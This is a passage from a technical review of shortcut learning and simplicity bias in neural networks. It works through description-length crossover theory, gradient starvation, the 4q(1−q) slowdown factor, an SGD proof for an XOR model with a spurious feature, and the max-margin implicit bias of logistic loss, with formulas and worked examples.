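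Random weights matter for training if gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on the same seven-input problem. Let ε(f) be the fraction of inputs on which f disagrees with the true function. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the random-draw picture gives

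$$P(f \mid m \text{ examples}) \propto P(f)\,\bigl(1 - \varepsilon(f)\bigr)^m$$

The first factor comes from the network and the second from the data. With functions grouped by complexity, the formula predicted the main patterns in what trained networks learned, across several target functions and training-set sizes.

In networks with tanh activations, raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias toward simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but the networks generalized much worse on simple targets. This happened because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the bias was no longer strong enough to offset that growth. Simplicity in this sense therefore depends on the network and its starting weights as well as on the feature.

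A shortcut that is sometimes wrong quickly becomes less likely to fit all the training data as the dataset grows. A background rule that fails on 5% of images has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of fitting 100 training images without a mistake. The realistic alternative to the core feature is therefore the background rule plus a list of exceptions, and that list grows with the dataset.

### Which cue wins when all are valid

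In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues applied the parameter-space argument to shortcuts. They used small pictures of geometric objects that differ in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set, the four cues always varied together, so each cue alone gave the right label. For example, the objects in the first class might all be small, red, square and upright. The test set contained every combination of the cues. With three classes, a network that follows only colour scores 100% when the researchers label the test pictures by colour, and 33.3% when they label them by any other cue.

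A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision Transformer, each trained ten times, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. The ResNet relied on it less than the others did and also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues alone explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that they also used a cue nobody had labelled.

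Scimeca and colleagues tested whether colour-following networks occupy more of parameter space. They trained ResNets to follow one chosen cue each, added random noise to the weights, retrained the networks, and recorded how much noise it took before each one stopped following its original cue. Networks that followed colour withstood the most noise, then those that followed shape, scale and orientation, in that order. Networks that stopped following one of the other cues usually switched to colour.

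They estimated complexity separately by shrinking the ResNet until it could no longer fit a cue's labels with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Order in which ResNet-20 relied on it | Rank by noise survived | Parameters needed to fit its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Ranking the four cues by parameter count matches the order of reliance exactly, while ranking them by noise survival swaps scale and shape. The exact match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24. The parameter count is also a rough proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. It measures how small a ResNet can be and still learn the cue by gradient descent, which is closer to ease of learning than to program length.

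### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose one feature has 1,001 equally spaced slabs and another has 21 slabs of irregular width. The first has 1,000 linear pieces, but describing it takes only about 10 bits, enough to state the number of slabs. The second has only 20 pieces, but describing it takes 200 bits if each boundary needs 10. The regular feature is therefore 50 times more complex by number of linear pieces but 20 times simpler by description length. In this case, the number of pieces better predicts how hard the feature is for a network to learn. Shah and colleagues note that gradient-based training fails on regular slabs when there are many of them, so they used only five and seven.

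Parity is a starker example. The rule "answer 1 if the number of ones is odd" fits on one line. But according to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), standard training fails to learn it even for a moderately large number of inputs. If only k of n bits count, the learner must also find out which ones. Naming five bits out of 100 takes about 26 bits, and *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) puts the number of examples with enough information to identify them at around k log n. The computation is believed to grow as a power of n proportional to k, which is not much better than trying every subset, and here there are 75 million. (A measure that does track this difficulty is Boolean degree, the number of bits a rule must combine at once.)

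Networks can represent short programs with small weights, even when training doesn't find those programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that for one class of networks, the smallest total weight size that can produce a string approaches a constant times K/log₂K as the string's Kolmogorov complexity K grows. A strict preference for small weights would thus amount to a preference for short programs. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches such weights, which is the question the parity results address.

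A program with a longer description length can also occupy a larger share of parameter space than a shorter one. The essay *Simple versus short* (2024) considers programs in which each symbol has a small chance of being misread. If a program still gives the right answer after a few misreadings, many of its neighbours in parameter space work nearly as well, so a Bayesian learner favours it. Such a program may need redundant code, which would make it longer than a fragile one.

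The claim that networks prefer simple features therefore has several meanings, and some of them are false for some features. The most useful definition of simplicity for predicting shortcuts would measure how hard a rule is for a particular kind of network to learn, and would allow for features that sometimes predict the wrong label.

### The price of a rule and the price of its mistakes

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a theory, based on the principle of minimum description length. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N training images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first transmits a rule that gives a probability for each label, then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the actual labels. A label to which the rule gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct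 prediction needs almost no extra bits and a confident mistake needs many.

Some of this cost is the same for every rule, because no rule can remove randomness in the labels themselves. Leaving that out, the expected total is

$$C(N) = L + N D$$

where L is the number of bits for the rule and D is the number of excess bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. The theory is that a trained network uses the feature whose rule has the lowest total cost.

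In Waterbirds, the best background-only score has a logistic loss of 0.20, or 0.29 bits per label. If the bird determines the label, the bird rule needs no extra bits per label, so its total description length is L.

Now let the shortcut rule cost L_s bits with an excess of D_s, and the core rule L_c bits with an excess of D_c. The totals are equal when

$$L_s + N D_s = L_c + N D_c$$

and solving for N gives the crossover

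$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_s}{D_s - D_c}$$

In an invented example, a shortcut rule has a length of 200 bits and an excess of 0.50 bits per label, and a core rule has a length of 2,000 bits and an excess of 0.05 bits per label. Then N* = (2,000 − 200) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 4,000.

| Training examples | Total for shortcut rule (bits) | Total for core rule (bits) | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,050 | Shortcut |
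| 4,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 2,500 | Core |

The denominator makes the crossover very sensitive to how predictive the shortcut is. If the shortcut's excess falls from 0.50 to 0.14 bits, N* rises from 4,000 to 20,000. If the two excesses are equal, as when q = 1 and both features are perfect, the lines never meet and the simpler feature is favored at any dataset size. Shah and colleagues found this with perfect features, and Scimeca and colleagues found it with equally valid cues. If the shortcut is both simpler and more informative than the core feature, as with the blurred photographs, more data favors the shortcut even further.

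For the full Waterbirds training set, 4,795 labels at 0.29 bits each come to about 1,400 bits. So the theory predicts that a network will rely on the bird only if the bird rule takes at most 1,400 more bits to describe than the background rule. That is about 170 bytes, the size of a short text message, which seems very little for describing how birds look. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description, because a pretrained network already contains much of the rule.

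### More data can also make things worse

More data helps the network avoid simple shortcuts, but the same argument predicts a second crossover, where the network switches from the core feature to a more complex one. For example, the photographs might come from two nature reserves, one where the waterbirds are mostly on the lake and another where they nest in trees. The background alone is no use, because the same background predicts opposite labels in the two reserves. But a network that could identify the reserve from its vegetation, or from a mark left by the camera, could then use the background to classify the birds.

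Such a rule takes a long description, so it loses to simpler rules on a small dataset. It can win on a larger one only if the reserve and the background together remove some uncertainty about the label that the bird leaves. In the invented example, the core rule has an excess of 0.05 bits per example. A third rule of 20,000 bits with no excess would overtake it at N = 18,000 / 0.05 = 360,000, so the core feature wins only between 4,000 and 360,000 examples. Beyond that, the network becomes more accurate on new photographs from the same two reserves and less reliable in a third reserve.

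Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can act as regularization. This follows from their theory only when the core feature doesn't fully determine the label and a complicated cue supplies the missing information. If the core feature does determine the label, the third rule is no more accurate than the core feature alone, so the second crossover never happens.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

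They tested both crossovers on a version of Colored MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with artificial colours. The task was to decide whether a digit was below 5. The pictures came from two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. At each dataset size, the researchers trained small networks from random weights, with two fully connected hidden layers of 256 units.

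In the test of the simple shortcut, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit gave it every time. Networks trained on few examples used colour, and those trained on many used the digit.

To test the second crossover, the researchers split the pictures equally between the two environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. The last column of pixels in each picture held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns used for that environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark as the data grew.

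To compare theory with experiment, Marty and colleagues needed a value for L. They used *prequential coding*, in which a network predicts each label after training on the examples before it. (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam’s Razor*, show that minimizing this code length amounts to minimizing training error and model complexity together.) For each feature they built a dataset in which everything else was shuffled, and measured the loss on new examples as the training set grew. The rule cost is the area between this learning curve and its final level:

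$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(\ell_i - \ell_N\bigr)$$

where ℓ_i is the loss in bits after training on i − 1 examples and ℓ_N is the loss of the final network. A feature that a network learns from a few examples has a small area and is simple by this definition.

They then varied the noise in colour and digit and the number of watermarks. For each setting, they compared the predicted crossover with the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The correlation between predicted and observed transitions was 0.976. Networks switched to the digit with less data when the colour was noisier, and from the digit to the watermark with less data when the digit was noisier. According to the main text, larger watermark banks delayed the switch to the watermark. One figure caption states the opposite, apparently by mistake, since a more complex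 watermark rule raises the numerator of N* and therefore the predicted crossover.

### How independent is the prediction?

The complexity of each rule is measured by training the same kind of network on the same kind of pictures that the theory makes predictions about. The predictions aren't circular, because each measurement comes from a separate run in which only one feature was informative, and those runs contain no information about what happens when two features compete. The measurements don't explain why digits take more examples to learn than colours. A convolutional network might also give quite different values, so they would have to be measured again.

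The formulas show more exactly what the theory adds. Marty and colleagues also allow for partly learned rules, such as one that recognizes only crude digit shapes. If ℓ(n) is the loss of a network that has learned one feature from n examples, and that loss is the same on the original data, then the cheapest partly learned rule for a dataset of size N is simply the one learned from N examples. Its total cost, this time including the unavoidable randomness, is

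$$C_{\min}(N) = \int_0^N \ell(n)\,dn$$

Under the theory, the network should therefore use the feature whose separate learning curve has the smaller area under it up to N.

A simpler guess is that the network uses whichever feature has the lower loss *at* N. Suppose a network learns nothing about the core feature from its first 200 examples and then predicts perfectly from it, while it learns the shortcut at once. Under the simpler guess, the network switches to the core feature at 200 examples, however predictive the shortcut is. Under the compression theory, it switches when the shortcut's accumulated losses reach 200 bits, which takes about 250 examples if the shortcut is right 75% of the time, 700 at 95%, and 1,400 at 98%. Real learning curves fall more gradually, so the gap between the two predictions would be smaller, but highly predictive shortcuts are clearly the best case for testing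 which is right.

This makes the correlation of 0.976 less informative than it looks. It would be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor, and the simpler guess might also correlate well with the results. Better evidence is that the points lie close to the line where predicted and observed transitions are equal. The experiments included settings where colour was right 98% of the time. The evidence still covers only one small architecture and one artificial dataset, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

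The theory also offers an explanation for the 2020 result on noisy features. In Shah and colleagues' dataset, the noisy linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples and perfect for the rest. The ambiguous examples can be identified by their position, so a rule can give each of their labels a probability of one half, which keeps its excess to only 0.10 bits per label across the dataset. The Waterbirds background has the same 95% predictivity, but its errors can't be identified in advance, so its excess is nearly three times as large. With an excess of 0.10 bits, adding a slab rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe is worthwhile only beyond 10,000 examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the slabs when they are the only feature, but too small for it to use them when the noisy feature is also present.

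A harder problem is that the candidate rules use strictly separate features. The theory predicts that reliance jumps from colour to digit at N*, but real networks shifted gradually around that point, and Marty and colleagues suggest that the networks were partly using both features. This may be normal for photographs. When a bird is half hidden and its background is informative but unreliable, the best rule combines the two at every dataset size, and there may be no single dominant feature whose point of replacement the theory could predict.

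## How learning the shortcut first slows the core feature

Description length may predict which feature a network ends up using, but it leaves out what happens during training. The order of learning matters because the features share one loss. Once the network classifies most images correctly from the background, those images have little effect on later weight updates, so little remains to drive learning about the bird.

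The slope of the logistic loss shows how large this effect is. At each step, an image with margin m influences the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Call this number the image's *pull*. At the start of training, every margin is close to 0 and every pull is close to 0.5. Now suppose that q = 0.95 and that the network has learned the best background-only score, which gives majority images a margin of 2.94 and minority images a margin of −2.94:

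| Group | Share of images | Pull per image at the start | Pull per image after learning the background | Share × later pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Minority | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The two groups' pulls on the background score now cancel out, so that score stops growing. Their pulls on the bird add together, because the bird gives the right label in both groups. But the combined pull on the bird has dropped from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of what is left comes from 5% of the images.

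### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described it as the most frequent features in a dataset preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They also analyzed a two-layer ReLU network under the strong assumption that each class consists of copies of a single input. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is then roughly inversely proportional to the class's frequency and to the length of its input vector. Doubling the length roughly halves the time, which suggests one way that amplifying a feature could make a network learn it sooner.

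*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates the effect with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, a two-layer ReLU network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. This was enough to bring the loss close to zero, even though the boundary ran very near the data. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and several other standard changes did not restore the curved boundary.

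Their formal analysis makes three assumptions. The network is wide enough for its neural tangent kernel to stay fixed, there are two classes, and only two features interact. Training minimizes the logistic loss plus weight decay. With a fixed kernel, the output is a linear function of the weights, and a singular value decomposition (a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions) yields the features. Each feature j has a strength s_j, which depends on the data and the network, and a response z_j, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

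$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

The theorem covers two examples, or two blocks of similar examples, with margins

$$m_1 = \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,z_1 - \delta z_2, \qquad m_2 = \delta z_1 + \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,z_2$$

The first example depends mainly on feature 1 and the second mainly on feature 2, but a small positive coupling δ means that feature 1 also helps a little with the second example. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that if feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2. A stronger feature 1 raises the margin m₂, which reduces the second example's pull, the main driver of the response to feature 2.

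In an invented case with δ = 0.3, s₂² = 10 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1, solving for the end of training gives:

| s₁² | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Margin of second example | Part of that margin due to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.07 | 1.63 | 38% |
| 100 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 2.21 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 0.32 | 3.36 | 91% |

With each row, the network classifies the second example more confidently but relies less on feature 2, the main feature that identifies it. The response to feature 2 does not reach zero, but the theorem guarantees only that it shrinks.

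The effect depends on the sign of δ. If feature 1 points to the wrong label on the second example, as the background does for a waterbird in a forest, the same equations give a response to feature 2 that rises slightly, from 2.05 to 2.11, as s₁² increases from 10 to 1,000. So starvation in this sense comes from examples on which the shortcut works, and counterexamples oppose it. The theorem doesn't cover datasets where the shortcut works on many examples and fails on a few.

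Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the mechanism by intervening on it with *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. In the fixed-kernel model, this removes the coupling because each example's pull settles at a level that doesn't depend on the other examples. In 2020 they trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, where blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This fits the theory, although the method had four extra settings to tune.

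Their result on coloured digits is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4% on test images whose colours mostly indicated the wrong label. But they had flipped a quarter of the labels, so in training the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time and its colour about 85%. The most accurate rule for that training set relies on colour, so starvation can't be the only reason the ordinary network relied on it.

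### The signal at the start of training

In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel built datasets of strings of +1s and −1s that include counterexamples. One set of bits determines the core feature, a separate set determines the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant. In the first kind of dataset, each feature is a parity, which is the product of its bits, and the shortcut is simpler than the core feature because it uses fewer bits.

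They first calculate how strongly the untrained network's gradient points to each feature. Consider a neuron whose weights are all +1, which is active when most of the input bits are +1. Its weight on bit j grows according to how well the product y·x_j correlates with the neuron being active. If j is one of c core bits, then y·x_j is the product of the other c − 1 core bits. So the signal depends on how well a majority vote over all n bits correlates with a product of a few of them. Write ξ_k for that correlation when the product has k bits. Compared with the signal on irrelevant bits, the signals have sizes

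$$\text{shortcut: } \left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right| \qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right|$$

where s is the number of shortcut bits. Since ξ_k shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), each extra pair of bits makes the signal about n times weaker.

With 101 input bits, a two-bit shortcut and a four-bit core feature, the shortcut's signal is about 78 times the core feature's at q = 0.9, and it is larger whenever q exceeds about 0.505. A simpler shortcut can therefore get a head start even if it barely predicts the label.

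The core signal doesn't contain q, so the shortcut doesn't slow the core feature at the very start of training. The slowing begins once the network has learned the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that the network learns the shortcut, but only for a procedure that trains one layer at a time.

### The factor 4q(1 − q)

Suppose one part of the network has learned the best shortcut-only score, of size log(q/(1 − q)), and the output of the rest is still close to zero. Each majority example then has a pull of 1 − q, and each minority example has a pull of q. Take any weight w in the rest of the network, whose output is h. Let A be the average of y·∂h/∂w over the majority group and B the average over the minority group. The gradient signal on w is the sum over groups of share times pull times average:

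$$q(1-q)A + (1-q)qB = q(1-q)(A+B)$$

Without a correlation, q is ½, the best shortcut score is 0 and every pull is ½. The signal is then

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 B = \tfrac14(A+B)$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives 4q(1 − q), the factor Qiu and colleagues prove for their Boolean data. At q = 0.9, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

| Agreement rate q | Core gradient relative to no correlation | Slowdown |
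|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 times |

The algebra works for any pair of features, as long as changing q alters only the sizes of the two groups, not the images within them. The more demanding assumption is that a separate part of the network holds the shortcut exactly at its optimum while the rest has learned nothing. That describes one moment in training, but the "slowdown" column is calculated as if that state lasted.

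Qiu and colleagues also give a formula for later stages, when the core feature has developed its own margin and the shortcut score has adjusted to match. The factor rises in these stages, so the slowing eases as the network learns the core feature, but it doesn't disappear. At q = 0.9, the factor reaches 0.58 when the core margin is 3 and approaches 2√(q(1 − q)), or 0.6, as the margin grows. At q = 0.99, the limit is about 0.2.

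### How much shortcuts slow real training

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on fresh random examples at every step, so the networks could not memorize them. They measured how much training the networks needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). Training took longer when the shortcut was simpler or the agreement rate was higher. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed training substantially.

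The factor 4q(1 − q) explains part of this. A simpler shortcut reaches its optimum earlier, so the gradient is reduced for more of the training, even though the factor itself doesn't depend on the shortcut's complexity. A shortcut about as complex as the core feature should cause only a short delay, because the network would learn both at around the same time. The theory doesn't predict how long that delay should be.

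Training time barely changed until q reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this threshold. The shortcut's initial signal may exceed the core feature's only above a certain q, and neurons that have learned a strongly correlated shortcut may be hard to retrain. But the curve might be explained without a threshold. The factor is still 0.84 at q = 0.7 and 0.64 at q = 0.8, so a smooth formula would also produce a curve that looks flat and then rises steeply.

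Even at q = 0.99, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, but this result depends on an unlimited supply of new examples. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature. One likely reason is that a network can memorize the minority examples in a fixed set, which raises their margins and removes the training signal that would otherwise have taught it the core feature.

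### When the network learns both at once

The other kind of dataset uses *staircase* features. A three-bit staircase is the sign of

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

and longer ones continue the pattern. Unlike a parity, a staircase gives partial credit. The first bit alone predicts its value better than chance, and learning each term makes the next one easier to find. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to natural features for this reason, and report that the loss curves also look more like those on real data.

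With a 14-bit core staircase, a 7-bit shortcut staircase and q = 0.9, networks learned the two features at the same time. The formulas for the data suggest that this happened because the signals for the first step of each staircase are almost equally strong. The first core bit alone matches the label in 60.5% of examples, and the first shortcut bit alone matches it in 62.5%. In the parity datasets, by contrast, no single bit helps predict the label.

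A shortcut can be simpler overall without being learned first, because the early gradient responds to the simplest useful part of each feature. Recognizing a bird may well resemble learning a staircase function, since a crude cue such as a white patch in the middle of the picture already helps. When the network learns both features at once, this also undermines methods that stop training early to find minority examples, because they assume the network has learned only the shortcut by then.

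### A proof for ordinary training

Qiu and colleagues' theory joins separate snapshots of training, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) follows the whole process for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, an exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits. The third bit, x₃, is a linear shortcut that equals the label with probability q, and the other bits are noise. Both layers are trained together on the logistic loss using online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a new batch of random examples at every step.

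Each neuron contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the output, where a is its output weight and w is its vector of input weights. The proof tracks four parts of w: the part along the shortcut, the part that helps compute the XOR, the part that works against it, and the rest. For every neuron, |a| and the length of w both start at a small value θ. The learning rate is η.

| Phase | What happens | Steps, ignoring constant factors | With d = 100, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01 |
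|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Shortcut weights take the sign of the output weights | √(log d / d) / η | 4 |
| Ib | Shortcut weights grow exponentially | log log d / η | 31 |
| II | Shortcut growth slows and core growth is suppressed | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | 152 |

Phase Ia is sign alignment. A neuron helps predict the label from x₃ only if its shortcut weight w₃ has the same sign as its output weight a. About half the neurons start with w₃ and a of opposite sign. In those neurons, the gradient pushes w₃ through zero. This takes very few steps, because w₃ is one of d coordinates and so starts with a magnitude of only about θ/√d, while each step moves it by an amount proportional to ηθ.

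**Phase Ib: exponential growth.** Once the signs match, w₃ and a reinforce each other, and in each step

$$\Delta |w_3| \approx \eta\,(|w_3| + \theta)$$

up to constant factors. The core part of w has a similar bound, but its extra term is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both parts can grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses the core feature yet. The shortcut is simply far ahead, because a linear feature gives every neuron a direct signal from the first step, whereas the XOR signal depends on the neuron already leaning in the right direction. At the end of this phase the network's predictions follow x₃ on nearly all inputs.

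**Phase II: suppression.** The typical margin is now about +γ for majority examples and −γ for minority examples. The shortcut weights change by roughly

$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\,w_3\left(q - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

Growth slows as γ rises and would stop at γ = log(q/(1 − q)), which is again the best shortcut-only score. The bound on the core part's growth contains the factor e^(−γ), so the core feature's signal shrinks exponentially as the majority margin grows.

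By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a sufficiently large constant C, the network's accuracy after about log(d)/η steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. Larger initial weights slightly reduce the number of steps. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network provably learns the XOR from about d examples, multiplied by a power of log d. The theorem shows that with the shortcut, this amount of data, up to small factors, is no longer enough.

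### The condition on the minority group

Besides technical limits on the width, batch size and learning rate, the theorem requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d:

$$1-q \ll \frac{1}{\log d}$$

Only Phase II of the proof needs the limit on the minority share. The proof follows training until γ reaches about log log d, when e^(−γ) has fallen to 1/log d. The minority share must stay below 1/log d, or the minority examples would begin to shrink the shortcut weights before the phase ends.

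This condition applies to a sequence of ever larger problems, so no single dataset can satisfy or violate it. A fixed share of 1% fails the condition because 1/log d eventually drops below 0.01, but only when the input has more than e^100 coordinates. No dataset could have that many, so the distinction between a shrinking share and a small fixed one matters more for the proof than in practice.

The theorem also gives the network's accuracy at a particular time. It shows that the network has not learned the XOR after a number of steps that would be enough without the shortcut, but it doesn't rule out that the network learns the XOR later.

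### What happens later with a fixed minority share

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated later training with d = 100, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. When the minority share was large enough, the shortcut weights grew exponentially, overshot and then shrank. Several neurons learned the XOR at around step 500, well after the 187 steps listed in the table for all three phases, although the missing constants make this a loose comparison. In networks with 50 neurons, the average minority margin started negative and became positive, and the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. With small minority shares, the minority margin stayed negative throughout the simulations.

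No theorem covers this recovery in the full network. For a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze simplified equations that drop the smaller terms. Assume that the shortcut has settled at its equilibrium, so that the margin is γ* = ln(q/(1 − q)), and that the core part is still tiny. In these equations the margin is |a|·|w₃| and the two factors are equal, so a² = γ*. The core part then grows exponentially at a rate equal to a² times the average pull. Since the average pull is 2q(1 − q), as in the derivation above, the rate is

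$$R = 2q(1-q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At q = 0.9 this is 0.18 × 2.20 ≈ 0.40, and at q = 0.99 it is 0.0198 × 4.60 ≈ 0.09. If the core part starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time at q = 0.9 and 84 at q = 0.99, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, that is roughly 370 and 1,690 steps.

In this idealized model, the core feature eventually dominates the shortcut with a minority group of any fixed size. In practice, the outcome depends on whether training lasts long enough and whether new minority examples keep arriving.

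The rate R and the factor 4q(1 − q) give different estimates of how much a higher agreement rate slows learning of the core feature. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 divides R by 4.3 but divides the factor by 9. In the single-neuron model, a stronger shortcut also enlarges the output weight a, which multiplies the core gradient and partly offsets the slowdown. Qiu and colleagues' derivation lacks this offset because a separate part of the network learns the core feature.

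In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the neurons that learned the XOR had small shortcut weights, which supports the second picture. The formula for R also gives implausible values at low agreement rates. It gives 0.19 at q = 0.6, less than half its value at q = 0.9, and 0 at q = 0.5, which would imply that the core feature is hardest to learn when there is no shortcut. This happens because the neuron's output weight comes entirely from the shortcut, so the formula is useful only as a rough guide to high agreement rates.

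### When longer training strengthens the bias

Simplicity bias can also grow during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study two-layer networks with very small starting weights and divide training into three stages. In the first, every margin is close to 0, so every example has a pull of ½ and the neurons don't influence one another. Each neuron's input weights v turn towards a direction that maximizes or minimizes

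$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \max(0, v\cdot x_i)$$

which measures how well that neuron alone tracks the label over the n training examples. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU.) Neurons in the best directions grow exponentially faster than the others and soon dominate the output. In the second stage they grow to ordinary size while barely changing direction. However wide the network is, it behaves like a small one with a single neuron for each of the best directions.

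Tsoy and Konstantinov prove these two stages for general datasets, under mild technical conditions. For the third stage, in which the loss goes to zero, they consider data with an XOR pattern, where G has four best directions. The dominant neurons keep growing, and everything else the network started with becomes negligible by comparison. This result assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way. They support this assumption with simulations, though they do prove that the four-neuron network reaches perfect accuracy under some conditions.

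Their data contain no competing shortcut, so the theorem does not apply directly to core features. To test what happens with a competing shortcut, they followed Shah and colleagues in placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, but used ten classes instead of two. In training, each class of photograph always came with the same digit, so q was 1. They scaled down a ResNet-18's starting weights 32-fold and trained it for 256 passes through the data. At intervals, they froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features, using images in which the digit no longer matched the photograph.

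This classifier never identified more than about 45% of the photographs, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Its accuracy rose early in training, then fell by about eight percentage points between passes 64 and 256. Removing the classifier's penalty on large weights eliminated the late decline but made the weights about 50 times larger. The network still carried information about the photographs, but it had become very faint compared with the information about the digits.

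Longer training therefore weakened the core feature here, whereas in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations it allowed the core feature to emerge. Counterexamples are the most likely reason for the difference. When q = 1, the factor 4q(1 − q) is zero, and the shortcut can keep raising every margin until no pull remains. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found simplicity bias when some training images were mismatched, so counterexamples don't remove it. Nobody has yet measured how many counterexamples it takes for the core feature to recover late in training instead of declining.

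## Few counterexamples, the loss function and the margin

When a training set contains only a few counterexamples, a network can memorize them instead of learning the core feature. Even a linear classifier may do this when the core feature alone would fit every example. This happens partly because the logistic loss keeps changing the weights long after the classifier predicts every training label correctly.

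### Where the logistic loss leads

Because the logistic loss never reaches zero, a classifier that already fits every example can always lower it by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights of a linear classifier are

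$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the *maximum-margin classifier*. Of all the linear boundaries that separate the two classes, it stays farthest from the nearest training example, at a distance of 1/‖ŵ‖. The theorem requires separable data, a small enough learning rate and a smooth loss whose slope shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The starting weights make no difference to the limit, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also notes.

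This result occurs because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The slope is about 22,000 times smaller at a margin of 20 than at a margin of 10, so late in training only the examples nearest the boundary still move it.

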